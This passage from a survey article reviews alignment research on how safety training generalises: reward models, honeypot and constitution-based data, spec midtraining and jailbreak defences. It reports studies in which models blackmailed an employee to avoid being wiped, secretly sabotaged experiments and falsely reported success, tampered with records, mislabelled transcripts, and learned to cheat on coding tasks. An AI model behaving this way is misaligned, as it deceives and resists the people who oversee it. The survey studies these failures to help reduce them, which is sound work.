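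Distribution shift can also affect the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed only 51.9% of the time. Testing a judge's prompt on the examples used to tune it will overstate its accuracy, as with any trained model. In another case, a change with no real content matched the judge's preferred phrasing and raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%.

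### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

So far, the prompts and people's preferences have stayed the same while the policy changed. A reward model may also have to score conversations unlike those in its training data, or reflect the preferences of people who labelled none of that data.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested this with three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. For each dataset, a small teacher model learned from half of the original labels and relabelled the other half. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned only from the teacher's labels, in a version of weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers tested this larger model on its own dataset and, without further training, on the other two in the same category. For comparison, they trained another 8-billion-parameter model on the dataset's original labels.

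These are two of the results for Llama models, as the percentage of pairs on which the model agreed with the test set's labels. The third row adds the paper's proposed remedy, called anchoring:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 (training source) | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless (training source) | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 70.0% | 90.8% |
| Large model, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 73.1% | 92.7% |
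| The same, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 73.4% | 93.4% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 72.5% | 92.6% |

The large model trained on HelpSteer3 with the teacher's labels did well on that dataset but little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. The two datasets are very different, with preferred responses averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. But the model trained on Anthropic Harmless did even better on PKU-SafeRLHF than on its own dataset, probably because the PKU pairs are easier to judge.

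The paper also estimates how much of the problem comes from the teacher's labels. On an unfamiliar dataset, the large model scored on average 6.4 points below one trained on that dataset's own labels. When the large model learned from its source dataset's original labels instead of the teacher's, the gap was still 5.2 points, so the teacher's labels accounted for 1.2. The other 5.2 points, over 80% of the loss, came from moving to another dataset, and better labels on the source dataset would not have recovered them.

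This compares a weak model's labels with the original ones, not RLAIF with RLHF. There, the AI judge is usually large and the final product is a trained policy. The original labels aren't all human, because GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, one of the helpfulness datasets.

Anchoring tries to stop the large model from losing general knowledge while it learns one dataset's habits. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty to the loss:

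loss = preference loss + λ × (squared distance between the two models' internal representations of the response)

A small λ of 0.0001 worked best. Anchoring added about 14% to the training time and reduced the average loss caused by the teacher's labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. On Anthropic Helpful, it raised the Llama model to the level of the one trained on HelpSteer3's original labels.

Anchoring failed on the same pair of datasets with Qwen models, where it lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4%, the same as the small teacher's, to 56.8%. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't solve the problem. Anchoring can also do little to reduce the 5.2 points that remain with the original labels. It helped a reward model pick the best of four responses, but the researchers did not train a policy with it.

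### Adapting to a new person's preferences

Some of the loss between datasets may come from people wanting different things, in which case no single set of scores can suit them all. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a reward model that uses a few comparisons by a new person to predict that person's next choice, without retraining.

This failed when the model saw only which response the person chose, and Sun and colleagues prove that for some people even unlimited examples would not be enough. Choices give little information about how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses a response that is 3 points better about 95% of the time and one that is 6 points better 99.8% of the time. The second preference is twice as strong, but the choices are nearly the same, and in their model no single correction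 for this works for everyone. Adding how long each person took to decide solved the problem in theory and improved predictions in their experiments, because response times depend partly on how strong the preference is.

The method is far from ready for use with large language models. The proof covers a one-layer transformer and assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a deeper network might not need response times. The experiments used synthetic data and records of human decisions, and predicting choices is easier than training a good policy. A team would also have to record response times while collecting labels. An AI judge's computing time could not replace them, because it does not indicate how strongly a particular user feels.

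## From chat to autonomous work

Distribution shift can also occur after training, when people give a model a different kind of work. In one of Anthropic's 2025 test scenarios, a model working as an email agent for a fictional company is given information that an employee is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. Models from many developers sometimes blackmailed the employee over the affair to try to stop the wipe. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

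*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same work, traces this agentic misalignment mainly to a gap in safety training. Most of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary RLHF on chats without tool use. This training had been enough for models used mostly for chat.

The team considered two other explanations: that the alignment training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, or that the model had learned it from training on other skills. They ran a scaled-down version of the alignment training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell only slightly and levelled off early, which suggests that the training was failing to fix the problem rather than causing it. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The team thinks the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story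 and falls back on how AIs behave in fiction.

Their remaining evidence is that better data fixed much of the problem. This is weaker support, because better data might reduce a failure whatever its cause.

### The same model with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) isolated the effect of tools by giving two models the same prompts and rules in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. The models never broke the rules when they could only write text, but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they could carry out transactions.

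Chat training can hide a problem without removing it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Standard RLHF on chat prompts then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues count this among several cases where bad behaviour survives only in contexts that resemble the original bad training.

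In one of their own experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked the same questions but requested answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. Training on the chats after the code, instead of alongside it, reduced misaligned answers much more. After 10,000 chats, the rate with the Python format was 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

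GPT-4.1 wrote the chat answers in both experiments, so AI-written data can leave this kind of gap too.

### Refusing the bait, with reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of "honeypots", scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as sabotaging a rival system. They sampled responses, kept about 10,000 in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average misalignment rate on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%, a small improvement given how closely the training data resembled the tests.

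They then sampled responses with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The AI declined the bait in both datasets, but explained why more fully in the new one. In one earlier response, an AI that assesses ship repairs spends most of its reasoning on how to achieve its goals before ruling out sabotage. In one new response, an AI notes that altering performance data would be falsification and plans to object through proper channels. Training on the new responses cut the misalignment rate to about 3%.

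The best dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, and it contained no honeypots. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests a tiered system, but says the people responsible for the grid should set the threshold.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
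|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, bait refused with more reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without improving the prompts | about 3 million | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the answers | about 3 million | 19% |

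The advice also led to better results on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. This improvement is a stronger argument for the advice than the saving in tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This difference is consistent with the experiment, although released models differ in many ways.

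The advice responses went through a final rewrite, while the honeypot responses apparently came from the added instructions alone, which complicates the comparison between them. In the rewrite, Claude read each conversation alongside the relevant section of its constitution and revised the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the advice was barely better than no additional data, as the last row of the table shows. Rewriting the honeypot responses too would show how much of the 28-fold reduction in tokens comes from the subject of the conversations and how much from better answers.

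The advice is also closer to the blackmail test than it looks. The team generated it by giving a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them and asking which principles in the constitution were relevant. The advice covers a very different setting but teaches much the same lesson about respecting human oversight.

Claude Sonnet 4 improved after training on advice data that it had written and rewritten itself, so this gain did not require a stronger teacher. As in Constitutional AI, the outside information came from a document written by people. The team got worse results when it filtered the honeypot responses with its RLHF preference model, which had learned from human preferences, than when it used a prompted AI judge. The team thinks the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these scenarios.

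### Documents, stories and unused tools

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) can also be used to train a model on the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred kinds of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand narrower kinds. It then drafted documents of each kind and rewrote them to better fit the constitution, and a final scoring step removed the poor ones. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on these documents and then on a generic set of chats.

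Training on a large dataset that emphasised stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 stories that showed an AI handling criticism calmly or setting boundaries reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The team doesn't know whether this psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would have the same effect.

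The blackmail rate kept falling as the set of documents grew to 350 million tokens, over a hundred times as much text as the advice. The result still looks weaker than the one from the advice, but the two aren't directly comparable because the base model trained on the documents had a much higher blackmail rate to begin with.

Documents and chats seem to teach different things. The team converted each set of documents into questions and answers with the same content, then trained separate models on the two formats. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Models still gave different answers depending on whether the question was what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so a model can evidently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

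The researchers also changed the reinforcement learning, keeping the users' requests but adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present. Performance on the honeypot tests still improved faster, by a small but significant amount. The tools and prompts changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

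To test whether the benefits would last, the team ran reinforcement learning for harmlessness on four versions of a smaller model, three of which had been trained on constitutional documents. The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed ahead throughout. This is a fairly easy test, because the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents.

Training that rewards cheating is harsher, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would withstand it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on documents saying that exploiting flaws in its reward was compatible with good behaviour, so that learning to cheat might do less damage to its character. The model appeared to believe the documents, but after reinforcement learning in an environment where it could cheat, it was more misaligned than a model given the same message in a prompt.

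Kutasov and colleagues list other limits. Their tests cover only some of the ways an agent could cause harm, and most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. They can't fully explain why documents teach the constitution better than chats do. Another developer's models might respond differently.

### Learning the spec before the examples

Examples of good behaviour rarely show which principle is behind them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could first learn the principle from documents, in a training stage added between pretraining and fine-tuning.

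To demonstrate the idea, they fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same chats, in which an assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie and expressed other such tastes. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not the chats showed these values less strongly.

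This is unusually clean evidence, because the examples were identical and only the explanation differed.

The team then wrote a spec about self-preservation, which argues, among other things, that fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They tested two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced. All the fine-tuning data consisted of simple conversations with one question and one answer:

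| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents first also cut the number of conversations the models needed to reach a given misalignment rate by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. This figure doesn't count the documents, which came to 41 million tokens. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, cutting 80,000 conversations to 2,000 saves 39 million tokens, about as many as the documents add. So the method may save little training text overall, though it still helps when good examples are scarce.

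For Qwen3, the advantage also disappears with enough data. With up to 80,000 reasoned conversations, the version without documents caught up, and both came so close to zero that the test can't show any further difference. This part of the study also trained each model only once. The documents may have taught something that ordinary examples teach more slowly. The spec addressed the same motive that the test probes, so the distribution shift was more from conversation to action than from one moral problem to another.

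Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. They started from five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed sub-rules, keeping the two expanded versions the same length. Both additions reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this behavior fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

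Training on documents about well-behaved AIs has had mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that it cut misalignment from 45% to 9% in models with 6.9 billion parameters, though the effect was weaker after post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports no benefit on realistic chat and agent tests.

### Rewarding good behaviour in ordinary conversations

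Documents and examples give a model text to imitate. In the 2026 OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether a reward could produce the same kind of transfer. OpenAI says the experiments used no document training beforehand.

They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. It also wrote a rubric for each conversation. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real. A good answer withdraws the claim and explains what the evidence does support.

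These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was the usual mixture. A baseline model trained only on the usual mixture, with the same amount of computation. The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the new data, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

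Some of these evaluations probably measure habits that the training had rewarded, such as honesty, in another form. So the team also trained a model whose 5% share of new data came only from health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant gains and 1 significant decline. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although its new data contained no coding examples. In the reverse test, a model whose new data excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

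Another control used the same conversations as the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It did not significantly improve scores on any of 10 evaluations, while rewarding the traits significantly improved scores on 7. The improvements therefore depended more on what the rubrics rewarded than on the conversations.

The improvement also carried over to tool use, which the new data did not specifically target. The misalignment rate fell from 91.3% to 67.8% in a test of deceptive tool use and from 68.0% to 39.4% in a test of scheming. These reductions are large, but the remaining rates are far too high for a model that works without supervision.

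Some of the gain came from refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared scores on only the prompts neither model refused. The average gain over 20 evaluations was still 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, but seven of the 20 tested the trained traits directly. The other 13 gained 0.061 on average, and scores hardly changed on the tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning. On those two tests, the improvement seems to come mostly from declining the task. That may be the right response to a harmful request, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses better judgement while working.

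The team also tested whether the model was harder to corrupt. They added prompts that told it to adopt a harmful or a helpful role, and averaged its scores on five health and mental health evaluations:

| Added prompt | Baseline | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Role that encourages forbidden mental health advice | 0.184 | 0.423 |
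| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The model with trait training resisted the harmful roles but responded to the helpful one about as much as the baseline did, so it had not simply become worse at following instructions.

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Scores on three broad alignment evaluations fell by an average of 0.36 for the comparison model and 0.10 for the one with trait training. But here the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

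### Mistakes that no single example reveals

An experiment by Google DeepMind on Gemini 3 Flash shows more clearly what work such methods involve. The researchers wrote a document of positive traits and had the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro produce two kinds of data from it: articles, emails and forum threads that described Gemini as having the traits, and chats in which the assistant showed them.

They tested the resulting models on four tasks unlike the training chats. These involved a therapy client with escalating delusions, an agent pressured to meet a target by breaking rules, a version of the agentic misalignment test, and an AI auditor that tried over five turns to provoke a lapse. Fine-tuning on chats produced mild to significant improvements on all four. Training on documents helped on most of them and often added to the benefit of the chats. General ability stayed about the same.

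These results came after weeks of failed attempts with documents, many of which severely damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the right traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. Other problems came from patterns across the whole dataset:

- Many chats showed the assistant asking for clarification. Each was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"
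- The chats contained no tool calls, so some versions became worse at using tools. On a test of rule-breaking, this could look like a principled refusal.
- Many documents told of a person who criticises Gemini and then realises that it was right. The team suspects that this sent a confusing signal.

A reviewer who reads one example at a time won't notice faults like these, so the team had a language model scan batches of examples for recurring patterns, then counted how often each appeared. They also mixed in ordinary training data, which reduced the damage to other skills. They advise teams on a small budget to save the best model for critique and rewriting, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the final rewrite mattered most.

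The problem with tool calls affects how to interpret any agentic safety score. A model that can't operate the email system can't send a blackmail email, so a test of misbehaviour needs a matching test of whether the model can do a harmless version of the same task.

### After the blackmail test

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores don't show that it has solved the broader problem, because it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios and the test has been public since 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that none of four recent models from several developers misbehaved in two of the published scenarios, and argues that training now covers them. The sample was small, with three runs per condition, but a public test becomes less informative once developers train against it.

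In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used simulations to look for new failures. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment, but its manager overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then reported success. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team it had done so. In another simulation, a company founder wants help hiding a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in one.

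The researchers searched for scenarios that would provoke failures and refined them against particular models, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. They show only that good behaviour on the old test doesn't carry over to every new one.

Lynch and colleagues also gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judges had to label whether Claude had complied, and the correct answer was always no. When told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used as examples of what future models should avoid, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told instead that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used this way, its error rate fell to 16.7%. In some of their written reasoning, judges explicitly stated that the correct label would train away behaviour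 they considered right.

Judges from other developers made this error much less often, in at most about 14% of calls. But the transcripts concerned values that Claude models hold strongly, and other judges might make the same error on other values. Removing the sentence about training reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 27.8%. Keeping the sentence but defining compliance more strictly reduced it to 6.7%, mainly because the judge then usually gave no label. A team can therefore avoid telling the judge what the labels are for, define the labels strictly, let the judge decline to label, and check some of its labels on morally charged cases.

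Models also fail in less dramatic ways than blackmail when they do real work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned.

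### Would human-written data have done the same?

The gap that chat-based RLHF left in these studies, and that AI-written data helped to close, came from what the training covered rather than from RLHF itself. Developers can collect human feedback on agentic tasks too, and RLHF on more varied prompts was one of the remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues also don't say how much of Claude 4's chat feedback came from people. Some of it may have come from AI, since Anthropic had published its method for AI harm labels three years earlier.

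Each of the studies changed something other than who wrote the data:

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 15% against 3% | How fully the responses explained themselves | The kind of scenario and the refusal |
| Advice, 19% against 1% | Whether Claude rewrote the final answers | The method for producing the conversations |
| Cheese preferences | The explanation in the documents | The fine-tuning chats |
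| Trait reward against helpfulness reward | What the reward favoured | The conversations |

In all four comparisons, AI wrote the data or the rewards on both sides. The studies show that AI-written data can generalise from conversations to autonomous work, but they didn't test whether human-written data can too. Results differ greatly between good and bad synthetic data, so knowing that a dataset is synthetic is little help in predicting whether it will work. Synthetic data can also do harm. In Dixit's experiment, harmless-looking records from an AI agent made another model leak more often.

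A direct test is affordable for the advice dataset. Its three million tokens are about 2.25 million words. If careful writers produce 500 words an hour at $50 an hour, writing all of it would take 4,500 hours and cost $225,000, less than the estimate for NVIDIA's set of human comparisons. A cheaper version would keep the AI-written prompts and drafts and have people do only the final rewrite, since that step mattered most, using the same section of the constitution. Distinguishing a 1% misalignment rate from a 3% rate would then take about 770 independent test runs of each model, which a team can automate.

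But at the same rates, people would need 450,000 hours to write 300 million tokens of documents, which would cost over $22 million. A model priced at $15 per million tokens could write the final text for $4,500, and drafts and rewrites would add a few times that. Even if people wrote better documents, few developers would pay for so many. For this method, the practical alternative to AI-written documents is a much smaller human-written set, and it isn't known how well that would work.

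## Whether alignment survives attack and further training

Some shifts work directly against a model's alignment training. Attackers write prompts designed to bypass it, and developers keep training the model for other purposes, sometimes with rewards that favour the opposite behaviour. A model that passes every test at release can still fail in either case.

### Teaching a model to reason over its rules

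A model that learns only from labelled examples has to infer the rules behind them, and attackers look for cases where it inferred the wrong ones. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Show it a prompt along with the relevant part of the safety policy, and have it reason about the policy and answer.
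3. Filter the results with a reward model that can also see the policy.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
5. Run reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

People write the policies, but nobody has to label the reasoning or the answers. Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but uses them only to produce training data, so the model being trained never learns the text.

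In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model works out what the user wants, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safety training) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without refusing harmless requests more often. It also reported that the safety training generalised well to situations it hadn't covered, such as unfamiliar languages and disguised requests. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models also differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison couldn't show how much o1's safety training contributed.

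In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the jailbreaks in these tests targeted models without this training, and predicted that new ones would target the reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several studies in which such attacks worked on reasoning models, including some trained to reason about safety.

Protection in other languages has also proved hard to pass from one model to another. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to copy the refusals of o1-mini, another o-series model. This made the models less safe, possibly because a refusal shows what to decline but not why.

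### Old behaviour under new reasoning

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied a version of deliberative alignment in which a stronger reasoning model writes the examples for a weaker one. They paired seven teachers with six students, all open models. Larger teachers behaved more safely but didn't reliably produce safer students. Small teachers damaged their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its performance on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

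The students were also inconsistent. Many harmful requests that succeeded on a single attempt got a safe answer in most of eight attempts.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with its own earlier version. For a prompt and response with L tokens in total, they calculated

average divergence = (1/L) × Σ KL( student after training ‖ student before training )

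where the sum runs over the tokens. Unsafe responses had a lower average, so when a student misbehaved, it was predicting words much as it had before the training. The two versions' internal representations separated safe and unsafe responses more clearly still. The training had apparently added a new way of responding without removing the old one.

This suggests a possible defence of generating eight responses and keeping the one whose representation is least like the old model's. This cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% for students also trained with reinforcement learning. It also lowered mathematics scores by about 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%. Keeping the response that the student was most certain of raised the attack success rate by 46% to 87%.

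### Defending against unseen attacks

Training on known attacks may protect a model only against those attacks. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) first used examples of refused requests and successful jailbreaks, but the resulting defences generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. They then switched to the kind of data Kutasov and colleagues had used. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 stories and conversations based on Claude's constitution. These dealt with difficult decisions, and none contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

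Lowet and Kurzeja used this text to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model without changing its original ones. They trained a second adapter on text from the same process but based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. The final model was

new weights = W + α × ( constitution adapter − control adapter )

where W stands for the original weights and α sets the strength. The subtraction removes whatever the two adapters have in common, such as the style of synthetic text. The combined adapter has about 426,000 weights, compared with 4 billion in the main model they tested.

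The constitution adapter alone raised the share of multi-turn attacks the model resisted by about 15 percentage points, and the combined version raised it by about 30. Safety instructions in the prompt worked about as well against short, simple attacks but helped much less against multi-turn ones.

The control adapter made the model easier to attack, which shows that the protection came from the ethical content and not from synthetic text in general.

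The combined adapter also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and made the model worse at coding and using tools. The effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families. Lowet and Kurzeja trained most of the adapters on base models, then attached them to the post-trained versions. This shows that an adapter can work in a model that has had ordinary post-training, but not that the adapter would survive that training, because it was attached afterwards.

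### Later training on something else

Developers usually go on to train a model on mathematics, code and tool use. If alignment training comes early, its effects have to survive this later training.

The study in *Alignment Pretraining* placed it very early. The team trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of them, synthetic documents about AIs that behaved well or badly made up about 1% of the text. The test was a set of short scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. The team had generated the documents from some of these questions and kept the others aside:

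| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions behind the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The benefit therefore lasted, though scores on general benchmarks were 2 to 4 points lower. But the later training included safety examples and no reinforcement learning, and choosing between two options is much easier than acting well over a long task.

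Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI put some of the same documents through a harder test in March 2026. They started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and made three versions:

- One trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, or about 340 million tokens.
- One trained on the same amount of text about badly behaved AIs.
- One had no extra documents.

All three then received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The team left out safety training because it could have masked or amplified the effect of the documents. The three versions ended up equally capable.

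On the two-option questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*. They were smaller still on questions less like the documents.

The order did not hold on seven chat tests. Both versions with extra documents did at least as well as the untreated one, but on five of the tests the differences were small. Documents about good AIs helped more on a blackmail scenario, while documents about bad AIs helped more on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports the odd result that, after post-training, its model with the bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

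The three versions' average scores on agentic tests did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected the chat and agentic scores more than either set of documents did.

Anthropic's documents seemed to last better. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, the versions trained on them kept their lead throughout later reinforcement learning. The studies differ in several ways:

| | OpenAI | *Alignment Pretraining* | Anthropic |
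|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | Various AIs facing a choice | The same | Claude's constitution, and stories about admirable AIs |
| Amount | 340 million tokens | About 5.5 billion tokens | Up to 350 million tokens |
| Later training | Mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety | Chats and preferences, some about safety | Chats, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Main tests | Two-option questions, chats and agentic tasks | Two-option questions | Scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave |

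The amount of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic used about as much as OpenAI. *Alignment Pretraining* also got most of its benefit from 500 million tokens added at the end of pretraining. After post-training, the model trained this way made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout pretraining. A larger model might need more text, though.

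The later training seems a more likely cause. Anthropic's later training rewarded the behaviour the documents described, whereas OpenAI's was unrelated to that behaviour. In addition, OpenAI's documents were about other AIs, and no later stage taught the model that it should resemble those AIs.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this link matters. The team had a model, guided by a constitution, write first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the text. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with the comments present from the start, only near the end, or not at all. They then gave all the models the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

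On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with comments from the start chose the risky option 18 points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model with late comments. With smaller models and a fifth of the text, these differences were only about 2 and 4 points, so small experiments may understate the benefit. The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations were written in the same reflective style as the comments. Adding the comments near the end was enough for resisting jailbreaks.

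The team then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The success rate of one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and including comments from the start gave no clear protection. All the models also did worse on the dilemmas, but those with early comments kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, equal to 5% of the chemistry examples, kept the success rate at about 2% for every model.

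So refusals can be less durable than broader preferences, but also easy to preserve. However, Minder and colleagues measured preferences by the probability a model gave to each option, because small models often give noncommittal answers in free text, so the result may not carry over to what a capable agent does.

A larger test, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), used deliberative alignment to train o3 and o4-mini against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work and hiding rule violations. Deception fell substantially but was not eliminated, and part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested. Later capability training removed some of the benefit, though Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, describe the loss as slight.

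### Later training that rewards misbehaviour

Unlike chemistry examples, a badly designed coding task can reward a model for breaking its rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on such tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws in their tests, but did not prevent the misbehavior from spreading.

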